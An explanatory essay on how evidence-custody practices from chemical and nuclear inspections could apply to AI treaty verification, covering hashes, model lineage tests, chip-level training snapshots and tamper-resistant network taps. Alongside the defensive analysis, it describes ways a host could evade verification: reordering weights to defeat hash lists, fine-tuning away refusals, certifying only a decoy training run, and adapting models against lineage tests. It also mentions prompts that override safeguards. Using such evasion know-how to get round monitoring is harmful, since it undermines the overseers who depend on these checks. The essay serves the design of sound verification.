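# Sample custody principles applied to model weights, training logs and AI audit artifacts

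## What sample custody does in chemical and nuclear inspections

Sample custody is the set of rules for handling physical evidence from the time inspectors collect it until a laboratory reports what it contains. Inspectors who check compliance with arms control treaties routinely collect evidence such as water from a chemical plant, soil, or dust from a shelf in a nuclear facility. The rules specify who takes the sample and who watches, how inspectors label, seal and transport it, which laboratories analyse it, and who keeps the remainder. A similar practice in criminal courts is called the chain of custody.

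Governments and researchers are discussing agreements that would limit AI development, for instance by capping the computation used to train a single system. The evidence under such an agreement would be largely computer files. Anyone with access to a file can copy it perfectly or alter it without leaving a physical trace, so it is not obvious which custody practices would still work. Nobody has yet inspected an AI system under a treaty, but chemical and nuclear inspectors have decades of experience.

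Custody rules exist so that a finding can hold up when someone disputes it. A state accused on the basis of a sample can respond that somebody swapped the sample or planted the material, that the sample picked up contamination on the way to the laboratory, or that the analysts misread their instruments. The state may be sincere or may just find the claim convenient, and the third countries that have to decide whom to believe usually have no sample of their own to test.

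In 2019 and 2020, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, gained access to three locations that Iran had not declared: Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. It found man-made uranium particles at each, and in 2025 it was still seeking an explanation from Iran. Because the finding rests on specks of dust, the IAEA has to be able to show that they came from those three places and not from an inspector's glove or a laboratory bench.

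### Sampling under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks compliance, and its permanent staff form the Technical Secretariat. The sampling rules take up a few paragraphs in Part II of the treaty's Verification Annex, which readers can find in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. They divide the work between the inspectorate, meaning the body that checks compliance, and the host, meaning the state, with its companies, whose site the inspectors visit. (The convention's own term for the host is "inspected State Party".)

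In an overview of its sampling work, the OPCW describes the narrow aim of proving that a particular listed chemical is present in a sample or absent from it. A yes-or-no question about one substance leaves less room for argument than a general judgement about what a factory is for.

Under paragraph 52, the host's representatives normally take the sample at the inspectors' request and in their presence. The inspectors may take it themselves only if the host has agreed in advance. They guard against cheating by the host by choosing what to inspect and watching the sampling. Because the host's own employee took the sample, the host will also find it hard to claim later that an inspector added something to it.

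Paragraph 53 then requires analysis on site where possible. The inspectors may bring approved equipment, which the Technical Secretariat keeps in its custody, calibrates and protects against alteration. The host may examine that equipment at the border and turn away anything that lacks the Secretariat's authenticating documents and devices. Alternatively, the inspectors may ask for the analysis to take place in their presence. The main instrument is a gas chromatograph coupled to a mass spectrometer, which separates a mixture into its components and records their masses. Chemists compare the readings with an OPCW database of known compounds. On-site analysis keeps the chain of custody short because the sample never travels, so fewer people can tamper with it. It also lets the accused see the result appear.

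Under paragraph 54, the host also has the right to keep portions of every sample or take duplicates, and to be present during on-site analysis. Paragraph 49 lets the host watch everything the inspection team does. Under paragraph 48, the host's representatives take the photographs that the inspectors request, and the inspectors decide whether the photographs match the request. Each side keeps a copy of every photograph, so neither can produce a different version without detection.

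When portable instruments are not enough, the inspectors may send samples to outside laboratories designated by the OPCW. Paragraph 57 requires at least two of these laboratories to analyse the samples. The head of the OPCW certifies the laboratories, oversees their standards and selects which ones to use. These paragraphs do not give the host access to the outside laboratories, so its protection there is indirect. The laboratories produce separate results, the host keeps a portion of the samples and has a right to copies of the data about its facility, and the final report must describe the equipment and methods the laboratories used.

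Laboratories return unused sample material to the Technical Secretariat, not to the host, and the Secretariat must account for all of it. If any were unaccounted for, someone could later present a false "sample" from the same site with a different result. Paragraph 60 also requires the inspection team to give the host its preliminary findings in writing at the end of an inspection, with a list of all samples and copies of documents that will leave the site. The team leader signs this document, and the host's representative countersigns it to show that the host has taken notice of it. The countersignature does not concede the findings, but it makes it difficult for the host to claim later that a particular sample was not on the list.

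To follow these rules, the OPCW splits each sample into eight aliquots, or measured portions. The host receives one as a reference sample, and the inspection team analyses two on site and keeps five in case off-site analysis is needed. A typical water sample is 250 millilitres, so an even split gives portions of about 31 millilitres. If the inspectors suspect a highly toxic agent in pure form, they dilute it at the collection point first. The team leader recommends to the head of the OPCW whether to send material off site. If two laboratories then receive one portion each, three remain for a repeat test.

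A host that disputes a finding can test its own portion of the sample, which provides a check on the inspectorate's honesty. The result will not convince everyone, because the host has held that portion the whole time. The sealed portions held by the other side allow a further test that does not depend on the host's honesty.

The OPCW names impurities left over from industrial processes, and "false positives" (results that show a banned chemical where there is none), as the biggest challenge, because they damage the credibility of everything else. The OPCW also acknowledges that the database may lack the compound a site produces, and that some companies insist on a restricted mode of analysis to protect their trade secrets, which can leave chemists unable to identify fully what a sample contains. AI inspections would face the same conflict between secrecy and certainty.

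The record is also limited by a lack of experience with the most hostile situation the rules foresee. The convention allows a state to demand a "challenge inspection" of another state that it suspects of cheating. When the OPCW wrote its overview, around 2014, no state had ever done so, and inspectors had practised the sampling for it only in exercises.

### Nuclear swipe samples

Nuclear inspectors face the same suspicions with much smaller quantities. The IAEA takes nuclear material samples to check a state's accounts of its declared uranium and plutonium, and environmental samples to detect undeclared material or activities. Most environmental samples are swipes, pieces of cotton cloth that an inspector wipes over surfaces to pick up dust.

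The IAEA's *Swipe Check* traces the method to Iraq in the 1990s. Bombing had destroyed a nuclear facility and conventional sampling was impossible, so inspectors wiped objects from the ruins with cotton towels. The towels picked up uranium at every level of enrichment, from depleted to highly enriched. The agency's instruments can now detect uranium and plutonium in amounts below one trillionth of a gram, which makes it very hard to clean a site well enough to hide what was done there. But a stray speck from elsewhere could also lead to a false accusation, so the handling rules have to be strict enough to prevent even trace contamination.

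Before the inspector leaves, staff assemble the sampling kits in a clean room and seal them. Inspectors open them only at the place they are going to sample. Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski described the standard 2001 kit in *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards*. It came labeled with an IAEA identification number and held cotton swipes in individual bags, larger bags for a second layer of wrapping, two pairs of clean-room gloves, and a collection sheet with instructions. The kit included a control swipe, which is usually meant to reveal contamination from the kit or the person handling it.

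Swipes then go to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria. Staff there screen them and replace their identity with a code that conceals the country and place of collection before sending them to partner laboratories in member states. The IAEA also includes quality-control samples whose content the receiving laboratory doesn't know, so it can detect when a laboratory reports uranium on a clean sample or misses it on one that contains it. The IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* describes two forms of analysis. Particle analysis examines individual specks, while bulk analysis measures the whole swipe, and the two often run in parallel in separate laboratories.

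The IAEA gives confidentiality as its reason for coding samples, but the coding also guards against bias, which matters at least as much in a dispute. Analysts who do not know which country a swipe came from cannot favour or disfavour that country, even unconsciously. This is important because of where the laboratories are. In August 2025 the IAEA counted 26 qualified laboratories, in 13 countries and at the European Commission. Those countries include the United States, Russia and China, whose governments take sides in most nuclear disputes. Inspected states must still trust the IAEA, because someone there has to keep the key that links codes to places in order to compare the results with what a facility ought to show. Since only the IAEA can read the codes, they do little to reassure a state that distrusts the agency itself.

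The agency depends on these outside laboratories because its own can handle no more than 20% of the environmental samples, according to Balsley, Humphrey and Baude (2024), in *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*. The yearly number of such samples rose from about 300 to about 600 over a decade, while the network hardly grew. Processing a sample took on average a month longer than in 2019. A new laboratory typically needs two to five years to qualify, so a new inspectorate could not expect to have independent analysis in its first year.

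The IAEA collected 600 environmental and 565 nuclear material samples in 2023. In 2025 it collected nearly 1,000 samples from nearly 3,000 field verifications, according to a video the agency showed at a symposium in November 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In 2025 the agency also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. Sampling works alongside these seals and cameras, which cover the months between inspectors' visits.

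### The four things custody has to secure

The chemical and nuclear rules differ in detail but serve the same four purposes, each of which counters a different objection that an accused state might raise.

The sample has to be what the inspectorate says it is, for example liquid taken from a particular tank on a particular day. The presence of both sides at collection, the identification number, the photographs and the countersigned list help establish the sample's identity and answer any accusation that somebody swapped it.

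The sample must also have stayed the same since collection. Seals, double bags and approved containers protect it, and an unbroken record shows who held it and when. Integrity is separate from identity, since an intact seal doesn't show that the right bottle was sealed.

The analysis also has to be free of bias from a government's wishes, an analyst's expectations or a badly adjusted instrument. Using at least two laboratories, removing names and including blind controls are meant to prevent such bias. The OPCW's designated laboratories also take annual proficiency tests. None of this helps if the sample was contaminated before it reached the laboratories, since both will find the same contamination.

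Finally, the accused state has to be able to check the result. This is why the host keeps a portion of the sample, has the right to watch and gets copies of the data. If it could not test a finding, it would have little reason to accept it, and its friends would have little reason to believe it. An inspectorate might still be tempted to drop this requirement, because its own staff can be confident in a result without it.

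Even if a sample meets all four requirements, custody cannot show who put the material there, or why, because it starts only when the swipe touches the surface. Sound custody would establish that there was uranium at the three Iranian sites, but the explanation of how it got there has to come from other evidence and from the state itself. Custody therefore answers the charge of planting least well. It can rule out planting by the inspectors during the visit, but not by somebody else before they arrived.

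### What an AI inspector would collect

Most current AI systems are neural networks, and a trained network is a very long list of numbers called the model weights. The weights determine how the system turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Anyone who has the weights, standard software and enough suitable computer chips can run the model, so a host would want this evidence to stay on its own site.

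Training is the process that sets the weights. The computer feeds the network a batch of data, measures how far its output is from the desired one (the size of this error is the "loss"), and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Then it takes the next batch. A large training run repeats this step a great many times on thousands of chips, over weeks or months. "Compute" is the usual word for the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. For language models, a common rule of thumb is

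compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens),

where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training text. A model with 500 billion weights that trains on 33 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ operations.

Chips fail during long training runs, so developers save copies of the model's weights at intervals. These copies are called checkpoints, and one run can produce hundreds of them. The training log records times, hardware, settings and the loss at each stage. A training transcript contains everything needed to repeat the run, including the code, the settings, the data in their exact order and the checkpoints. Re-execution means running part or all of that recorded computation again to see whether it gives the recorded result.

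Audit artifacts are what an audit of a model produces or relies on, including the test prompts, the model's outputs, the scores and the auditors' notes. They resemble a laboratory's readings of a soil sample more than the sample itself, and someone who doubts them will want to know how the auditors obtained them.

Nearly every proposal for handling such files uses two tools from cryptography. One is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size, even a two-terabyte file holding a trillion model weights at two bytes each. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single bit produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

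A hash can also serve as a commitment. The host gives inspectors the hash of a secret file but keeps the file itself. If inspectors later gain access to the file, they compute its hash again, and a match shows that it is the file the host committed to. If the content is easy to guess, such as a yes or a no, the host adds a long random number before hashing so that nobody can find the answer by hashing every possibility.

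A digital signature shows which key was used to sign a piece of data, and that the data has not changed since. Only the signer's secret key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A seal on a bag serves a similar purpose, but a thief who copies a secret key can sign as its owner without breaking anything.

Of the four requirements, these tools meet integrity well but identity much less well. A hash recorded in March can prove that a training log hasn't changed since then, but not that the log was accurate when it was hashed.

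### International agreements and an invented case

As of December 2026, no international agreement provides for inspections of AI systems. The closest is a political declaration from November, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories are nine heads of state and government and nine companies, including France, the United Kingdom, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States or China. They name verification among their urgent aims, and the developers undertake to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the declaration contains no limit on compute, no right of access to sites and no rules on evidence. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed a treaty to found an intergovernmental AI body based in Shanghai, as Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded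 in Shanghai*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) points to the growing distance between the two leading AI powers that summer. The lawyers Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states could constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that can be verified and independently audited. For now, custody of AI evidence under a treaty exists only as proposals, prototypes and tools borrowed from other fields.

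To test these principles, suppose two rival states, A and B, have agreed that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ operations. A company in State A trains a model with 500 billion weights. State A declares that the run stopped at the limit, after about 33 trillion tokens, and that the last checkpoint from that day is the finished model. State B says training continued for several more weeks.

Further training changes the values of the weights but not their number, so file size cannot distinguish the checkpoint State A declares from the one State B suspects. State A can offer the declared checkpoint, a training log that ends on the right day, and an audit record with test scores that fit a model of that size. State B can reply that the checkpoint is genuine but is not the model the company uses, that someone cut the last weeks from the log, and that the auditors tested whatever State A gave them.

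State A has its own reason to want good custody rules. Suppose B produces a file of weights from training well past the limit and says a defector copied it from A's data centre. If A did stop when it says it did, it needs a way to show that the file didn't come from its run.

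## What counts as a sample of an AI system

A chemical inspector can judge a whole tank from a few millilitres if the liquid is well mixed, because every portion then has the same composition. If the liquid has separated into layers, the inspector stirs it first or draws from several depths. AI training has no equivalent of stirring because each step changes the weights, so a checkpoint from day 20 is an exact record of the model on that day only. Even if State A handed over every checkpoint up to the compute limit, and all of them were genuine, State B could still suspect that later ones exist.

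A checkpoint, like a bottle of river water, is a sample from one moment. The bottle shows what the river carried when the inspector filled it, but not what a factory discharged two days later. To learn how the river changes over time, the inspector needs a series of bottles and some assurance that the series has no gaps. How much evidence makes an adequate sample therefore depends on the rule being checked.

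### The evidence that each rule needs

For model weights, the sample is the complete file of one checkpoint and the code that defines the model's architecture. With both, inspectors can run the model and find out what it can do now, to the extent that their tests reveal its abilities.

For a training log, the sample is the record of the whole run on all the machines involved, because a missing week of records could hide a week of training. The log shows only how the developer claims to have made the model, and checking that claim requires a full training transcript. Audit artifacts show what a particular test found. A score means little without the test prompts, the settings and the hash of the model that the auditors tested. Without the hash, the score could belong to any model.

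*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out nine hypothetical rules, including regular safety tests and limits on military models, and sketches how to express each as a rule about models, data and code. Much of the inspectorate's work is the same under all nine, because it has to establish which models, data and code the host actually used before it can test them, although the most useful file varies from rule to rule.

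To check a compute limit, inspectors can count the weights in a file, but they have to get the number of training tokens from the log or the transcript. Training on another 5 trillion tokens would add 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to State A's run, 15% of the limit, and the file would contain no record of them. High audit scores might raise suspicion, but better data or a better training method would also produce them.

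Even a flawless transcript covers only the run it describes. To address undeclared training, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that data centres keep a register of what their chips do. Inspectors would check the register, partly by re-running declared work, and then determine whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a violation.

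If the treaty bans certain training data, the evidence is the data in the transcript. The weights are a poor substitute because a model that reproduces a banned document gives grounds for suspicion, but a model may also have trained on the document without memorising it. Baker and colleagues expect their methods to work for rules about, say, 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily for rules about all of it, because a developer can train on a small banned dataset with very little compute.

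A rule that allows only approved models requires inspectors to compare the model in use with the approved one. Scher and Thiergart call a model evaluation authentic if the code and weights tested are the same as those used in deployment or training. The file that inspectors compare with the approved model must come from the machines that run the model in use, and establishing which hardware a file came from is a separate problem.

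Weights are much less informative for checking compliance with a ban on certain uses, since the same file can draft advertisements and search for software vulnerabilities. To check such a ban, inspectors need deployment records of the prompts, the outputs and the model's calls to other software.

Testing the host's public products doesn't solve these problems. Baker and colleagues point out that such tests miss systems the host keeps private, and that a dishonest host might recognise the test and change the answers. If a model helps with something dangerous, inspectors also can't tell from its answers whether somebody removed its safeguards through further training or the safeguards never worked.

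### Bytes, behaviour and lineage

The approved-models rule and the dispute over the defector's file both depend on whether two models are "the same", which can mean three things. Models are the same in bytes if their files match bit for bit. They are the same in behaviour if they respond alike to every input. Inspectors can disprove this with one clear difference but can never fully prove it, because they can try only some inputs. Models share a lineage if one descends from the other, or both from a common ancestor, through further training, compression or merging. A hash shows only whether the bytes are the same, and ordinary engineering often changes the bytes while leaving the behaviour or the lineage intact.

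Compression is the most common example. To save memory, developers quantize a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, State A's model shrinks from 1 terabyte to about 250 gigabytes. The quantized copy has the same lineage as the original but a different hash, and its behaviour is often hard to tell from the original's. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of three statistical tests could reliably detect 8-bit copies of two of the three models from their answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that another test detected quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time.

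Inspectors can conclude very little from a hash mismatch between a quantized copy and the file that the host committed to. The host can resolve the mismatch by declaring the compression program and its settings. Inspectors then compress the committed file the same way and hash the result, which will match the copy's hash as long as the program gives identical output every time.

It is harder to decide whether a lightly fine-tuned copy counts as the same sample. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small dataset for a particular purpose. It changes the bytes, but the copy still descends from the original model. The copy may behave like the original on nearly every input and differ only on the few that matter, for instance if the fine-tuning taught it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The hash shows that the file has changed but not by how much. To show that a change was harmless,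 the host would have to provide the transcript of the fine-tuning as well.

The oddest case is a network whose internal units are in a different order. Hidden units are the intermediate values that a network computes between its input and its output. Take a tiny network with two of them, where f is a fixed function:

output = 2·f(3x) + 5·f(7x)

Swapping the units gives 5·f(7x) + 2·f(3x), which is the same sum, though on a real computer rounding can alter the last digits. But the weights are now stored in a different order, so the hash changes. A layer with only ten hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and real layers have thousands of units. A host could easily give every data centre a differently ordered copy of a banned model, and no copy would match the hash on the inspectors' list.

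Reordering can also be innocent. A common file converter reorders the weights of Llama-family models, and Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) had to undo this in *modelDNA*, a tool for tracing the ancestry of published models. If the host discloses the new order, inspectors can restore the original order and compare hashes again.

### Model fingerprints and lineage tests

When a host cannot or will not explain a hash mismatch, inspectors need to compare model fingerprints. A model fingerprint is a set of measurements that, unlike a hash, should stay similar when somebody compresses, fine-tunes or reorders the model.

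Such a fingerprint has already led to one public dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted an analysis that found a correlation of 0.927 between the pattern of certain weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model and in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Huawei's laboratory replied that it had not built its model by further training another company's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The analysis then disappeared from the site where the group had posted it, but The Decoder found an archived copy.

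According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued for days over the similarity score alone until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which range from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. A similarity score is hard to interpret without such a baseline, just as a swipe result is hard to interpret without a control swipe. No neutral party could repeat the calculation either.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, generate the comparison from the models themselves. Training starts from random weights, and the order of the hidden units at that point is arbitrary. A model's descendants normally inherit the order, while an unrelated model has no reason to share it. The test measures how similar two models are, shuffles the hidden units of one of them many times, and measures again after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the original order should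 do no better than the shuffled ones. In essence,

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as similar as the original) / (1 + number of shuffles),

so a pair that beats all of 99 shuffles gets a p-value of 0.01. An unrelated pair would do that well about one time in a hundred. This suits a treaty, because the inspectorate can fix the risk of a false accusation in advance. The guarantee also needs assumptions about the training of only one of the two models, so a state can apply the test without trusting whoever supplied the other file.

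Someone can defeat this version of the test by reordering the hidden units after copying a model. The same researchers propose a more robust version that first matches the units of the two models. It separated related from unrelated pairs just as well, but its p-values are supported only by experiments, not by a proof.

Other tests use different traces. Bin Adil and Aamir read up to about 2% of a model's weights, always from the same positions, and compare them with a library of known models. For this narrow purpose, a small portion of the file represents the whole, much as an aliquot does. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares mathematical summaries of the weights. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) feed 200 texts through both models and measure how much each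 layer changes the text's internal representation. They use only the sizes of these changes, which reordering does not affect.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) needs only a suspect model's answers to test whether it descends from the original model. The test uses 40 multiple-choice questions on which the original consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely chooses, and checks whether the suspect gives the same wrong answer. Scholars trace the descent of manuscripts in a similar way, from the variants that copyists pass on.

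| Test | What inspectors need from the suspect model | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | weights | 69 of 69 | rate fixed in advance |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | up to 2% of the weights | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 |
| *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* | weights | 27 of 30 | 4 of 90 |
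| Tang and colleagues | internal values of the running model | 98 of 98 | 0 of 672 |
| Zhang and colleagues | answers | 86 of 98 | 1% |

These results are good, but they come from small trials. Finding no errors in 107 pairs is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the same models appear in many pairs. Most of the models were also far smaller than State A's. Results also depend heavily on the method. Tang and colleagues tried three older fingerprints that compare internal representations, and at a fixed threshold these correctly classed 0%, 2.1% and 28.6% of the unrelated pairs as unrelated, probably because models trained on similar text represent it in similar ways. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, four rival tests that use only the models' answers detected between 7% and 19% of related pairs, although the best rival reached about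 82% once every model received its questions in the same plain format.

Few of these trials involved an opponent with a state's resources. Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test, and they draw their questions from a public collection that a host could train against. They advise against using the result as the sole basis for enforcement. The accuser may also cheat. *SELF* (2025) describes how a malicious accuser could exploit one earlier method by choosing inputs that make unrelated models look alike. Under a treaty, State B should not be able to pick the test inputs by itself.

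Tests that compare weights also cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an old one. The new model can acquire much of the old one's ability without sharing any weights, and Zhu and colleagues define the two as independent. Comparing outputs is only partly effective. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares the words that models predict, ranked the true starting model first for just one of five distilled models. The weight tests would also fail to link a model to a second one that its host trained from scratch on the same data. Zhu and colleagues trained two such models, and their tests correctly treated them as unrelated.

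A lineage test may not tell States A and B where the defector's file came from. If the file is unrelated to A's declared checkpoint, it did not come from the declared run, though it could still come from a secret one. If the two are related, A may have trained past the limit, or somebody may have stolen the declared checkpoint and continued training it elsewhere. The test can't distinguish these explanations because its designers built it to ignore further training. Zhu and colleagues matched one model to its ancestor even after it had been trained on another 750 billion tokens.

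It is also hard to tell closely related models apart by testing their behaviour. *API-TAIL* (2026) examines whether a provider secretly answers some requests with a different model, and the hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When that release supplied a tenth of the answers, 200 requests were enough to detect it 33% or 69% of the time, depending on the set of prompts. On the developer's own platform, with long answers, the detection rate never exceeded 7%. State B's suspicion concerns two versions of a model a few weeks apart, so State B would need the training record to make its case.

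### The rest of a deployed system

Users rarely interact with model weights alone. The operator usually adds a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before each conversation. Sampling settings control how randomly the model chooses each word. The model may also have tools, such as a web browser or a program that sends payments, and a scaffold, which is software that calls the model repeatedly and feeds the results back to it. Some operators also load an adapter, a small file of extra weights that modifies the main model. An inspector who hashed only the main file would find a match and miss the adapter.

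These additions can change behaviour more than compression does. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* reports a test that missed some 8-bit copies, which behaved nearly the same as the original models despite having different bytes. The same test reliably detected hidden prompts designed to override a model's safeguards in all six trials, even though the weights were unchanged.

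Lineage tests will not reveal the additions either. Zhang and colleagues define a model instance as a model plus the configuration in which it runs. When they varied the prompts, the sampling settings and the documents available to the model, their test still recognised 93.5% of related pairs. The test is therefore useful for tracing a model, but it is largely unaffected by the parts of the system that an operator can change quickly.

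Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, illustrate the problem with an invented case in which an AI financial adviser starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that built the model has the weights and training data, and can trace the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples. The firm that deployed it has the prompts, the documents the system searched and the records of its tool calls. It can use these to show that the stored documents alone don't reproduce the behaviour and that the policy checks ran as configured. A regulator who sees only the answers can establish that the system behaves badly but not why. Each party's evidence is authentic but can support a different conclusion.

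They also argue for a verifiable, timestamped record that links an observed behaviour to the exact model version, configuration, stored documents and serving conditions that produced it. No such mechanism is in standard use. Some of this evidence changes or disappears within minutes, so preserving it requires specialised methods.

A host may not have to hand over a whole system. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposed an approach for military systems such as drones, where a treaty might require a human to decide on the use of force. Inspectors would examine only the subsystems relevant to that rule, such as weapons release, and leave the secret parts closed. They would also trace where the examined subsystems get their instructions. If commands can come from a closed part, inspectors have to assume that an AI could be issuing them.

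By the same reasoning, a sample of AI evidence is incomplete if something outside it could change the answer to the question under the treaty. The main file is enough to show how many weights State A's model has. To check that A uses the model only for permitted purposes, inspectors would also need the prompts, adapters, tools and records of use from every place where A runs it.

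## Tying a file to the machine that produced it

In a chemical inspection, custody starts when the inspector watches the host's employee fill the bottle from the tank, so the inspector knows where the liquid came from. Nobody can watch a checkpoint form in the memory of thousands of chips, so an AI inspector usually first sees the file when the host hands it over. A hash taken then can show whether the file has changed since, but not where it came from.

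### Intact records of the wrong run

Suppose State A's company carried out two training runs. One stopped at 10²⁶ operations, and the other continued for three weeks past that limit and produced the model the company now uses. State A hands over the checkpoint, log and transcript of the first run. Each file has a valid signature from the company's key and matches a hash that State A deposited months ago. State B's experts re-execute parts of the transcript and get the recorded results. The records are genuine and intact, but they come from a different model than the one the company uses.

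This deception would require A to pay for two runs, but *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes that a state might spend twice the cost of a forbidden run to conceal it.

The signatures don't help State B either, because the company could sign the records of either run with the same key, on any computer. To establish origin, inspectors need a record made at the machine while it was working, and one that the host could not freely control. Proposals for obtaining such a record differ mainly in where the recording device sits and who has to trust it.

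### Snapshots from the chip itself

Shavit proposes building the recorder into the chip. Developers divide a large model's weights among many chips because one chip's memory can't hold them all, and each chip updates its part at every training step. The chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) would interrupt training at random moments, copy that chip's part of the weights to the host's storage and compute a hash. It would then either keep the hash in memory that no other program can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the inspectorate trusts. The timing has to be random because someone who knew the schedule could load other weights just before the firmware made its copy.

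Inspectors later choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read out the hashes. For each hash, the host has to produce the matching weights, a transcript of the training, and separate proof that the training described in the transcript produced those weights. Records of A's first run would not match hashes from chips used for the second.

State B would not need to inspect many chips. Suppose A's second run used 20,000 Nvidia H100s, which can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that they reached 40% of that speed in practice. The run would hit the limit after about 145 days and need another 22 days for 5 trillion more tokens. Shavit's worked example has each chip take one snapshot every ten days on average. The chance that a given chip took at least one in those 22 days is then

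1 − e^(−2.2) ≈ 89%.

If A owns 200,000 chips, a randomly chosen one has about a 9% chance of holding an incriminating hash, and 25 inspections give B a 90% chance of finding one. The number of inspections needed grows roughly in proportion to A's total stock. Shavit guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, because a run that stops just past the limit leaves very few incriminating snapshots.

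Shavit estimated that a worldwide system would need about 232,000 chip inspections a year to catch training runs of 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The inspectorate would have to trust the firmware, the chip's secret key and the company that supplied both. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards. Inspection is less useful if the chipmaker colluded with the host and built in a way to switch off the logging. The same chips also run climate models and other work unrelated to AI, so Shavit would exempt some chips until the firmware can reliably recognise training. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the host allows inspectors to monitor.

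The snapshots remain a proposal, but developers have built some related tools. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype from the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security. It uses the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers, to record hashes of the firmware and important system files when the server starts. A certificate then binds the training code and data to the resulting weights. This would be good evidence of how a certified model was produced, but it would not reveal a run that A chose not to certify. The prototype covered only fine-tuning with public data on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no outside auditor had examined it.

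Some commercial AI chips already offer attestation, which provides evidence of what software the chip is running, and confidential computing, which creates a protected area inside the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* calls these products a patchwork and proposes extending them to an entire data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras.

### Why rival states distrust each other's chips

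All these tools require State B to rely on a chip in State A's building. B has to worry that a chip made by A's industry produces false records, and A has to worry that a chip supplied by B leaks the weights.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya proposes that each state distrust any processor it did not make and assemble itself, even after inspecting it. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip just by changing the silicon's chemical treatment. This adds no parts and leaves the layout unchanged, so it is hard to detect even with an electron microscope. According to the draft, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for checking warheads and other treaty items, and failed with anything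 beyond extremely simple chips.

Cankaya therefore proposes that each side keep its own processors and that the two share only parts with no electronics in them. The most important is the optical splitter, which in its simplest form consists of glass fibres fused so that light entering one leaves through two. It has no memory and runs no program. Both sides can examine splitters under a microscope, or remove one without warning and take it apart in a laboratory. Another such part, the optical isolator, lets light through in only one direction.

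A splitter on the outgoing cable gives State A an exact copy of everything State B's device sends. A calculates what the device should have sent and compares it with the copy to detect any extra data. B's device might still hide a message in the timing or physical properties of the light. To prevent this, A retransmits the signal with its own equipment, and B uses another splitter to check that A changed nothing. Each side then has to trust its own chips and the glass, but not the other side's chips.

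This arrangement would suit the United States and China better than most countries. A state without a chip industry has no processor that meets Cankaya's standard, and neither does an international agency. They would have to borrow an ally's hardware, or run devices from several suppliers side by side and hope the suppliers are not all working together.

### Network taps that send out only hashes

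A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. In Cankaya's system, taps inside the data centre record its traffic as hashes, and inspectors later check a random sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would record hashes of the traffic on every cable between the AI chips and the outside world.

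Each data packet has some content and a header that helps deliver it. The gateway first overwrites the parts of the header where the host could hide a message. It fills some of these parts with random numbers, which neither side may choose alone. Each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and a fixed rule combines them, so the result is unpredictable as long as one side chose at random. The gateway then releases the packets on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information their timing could carry.

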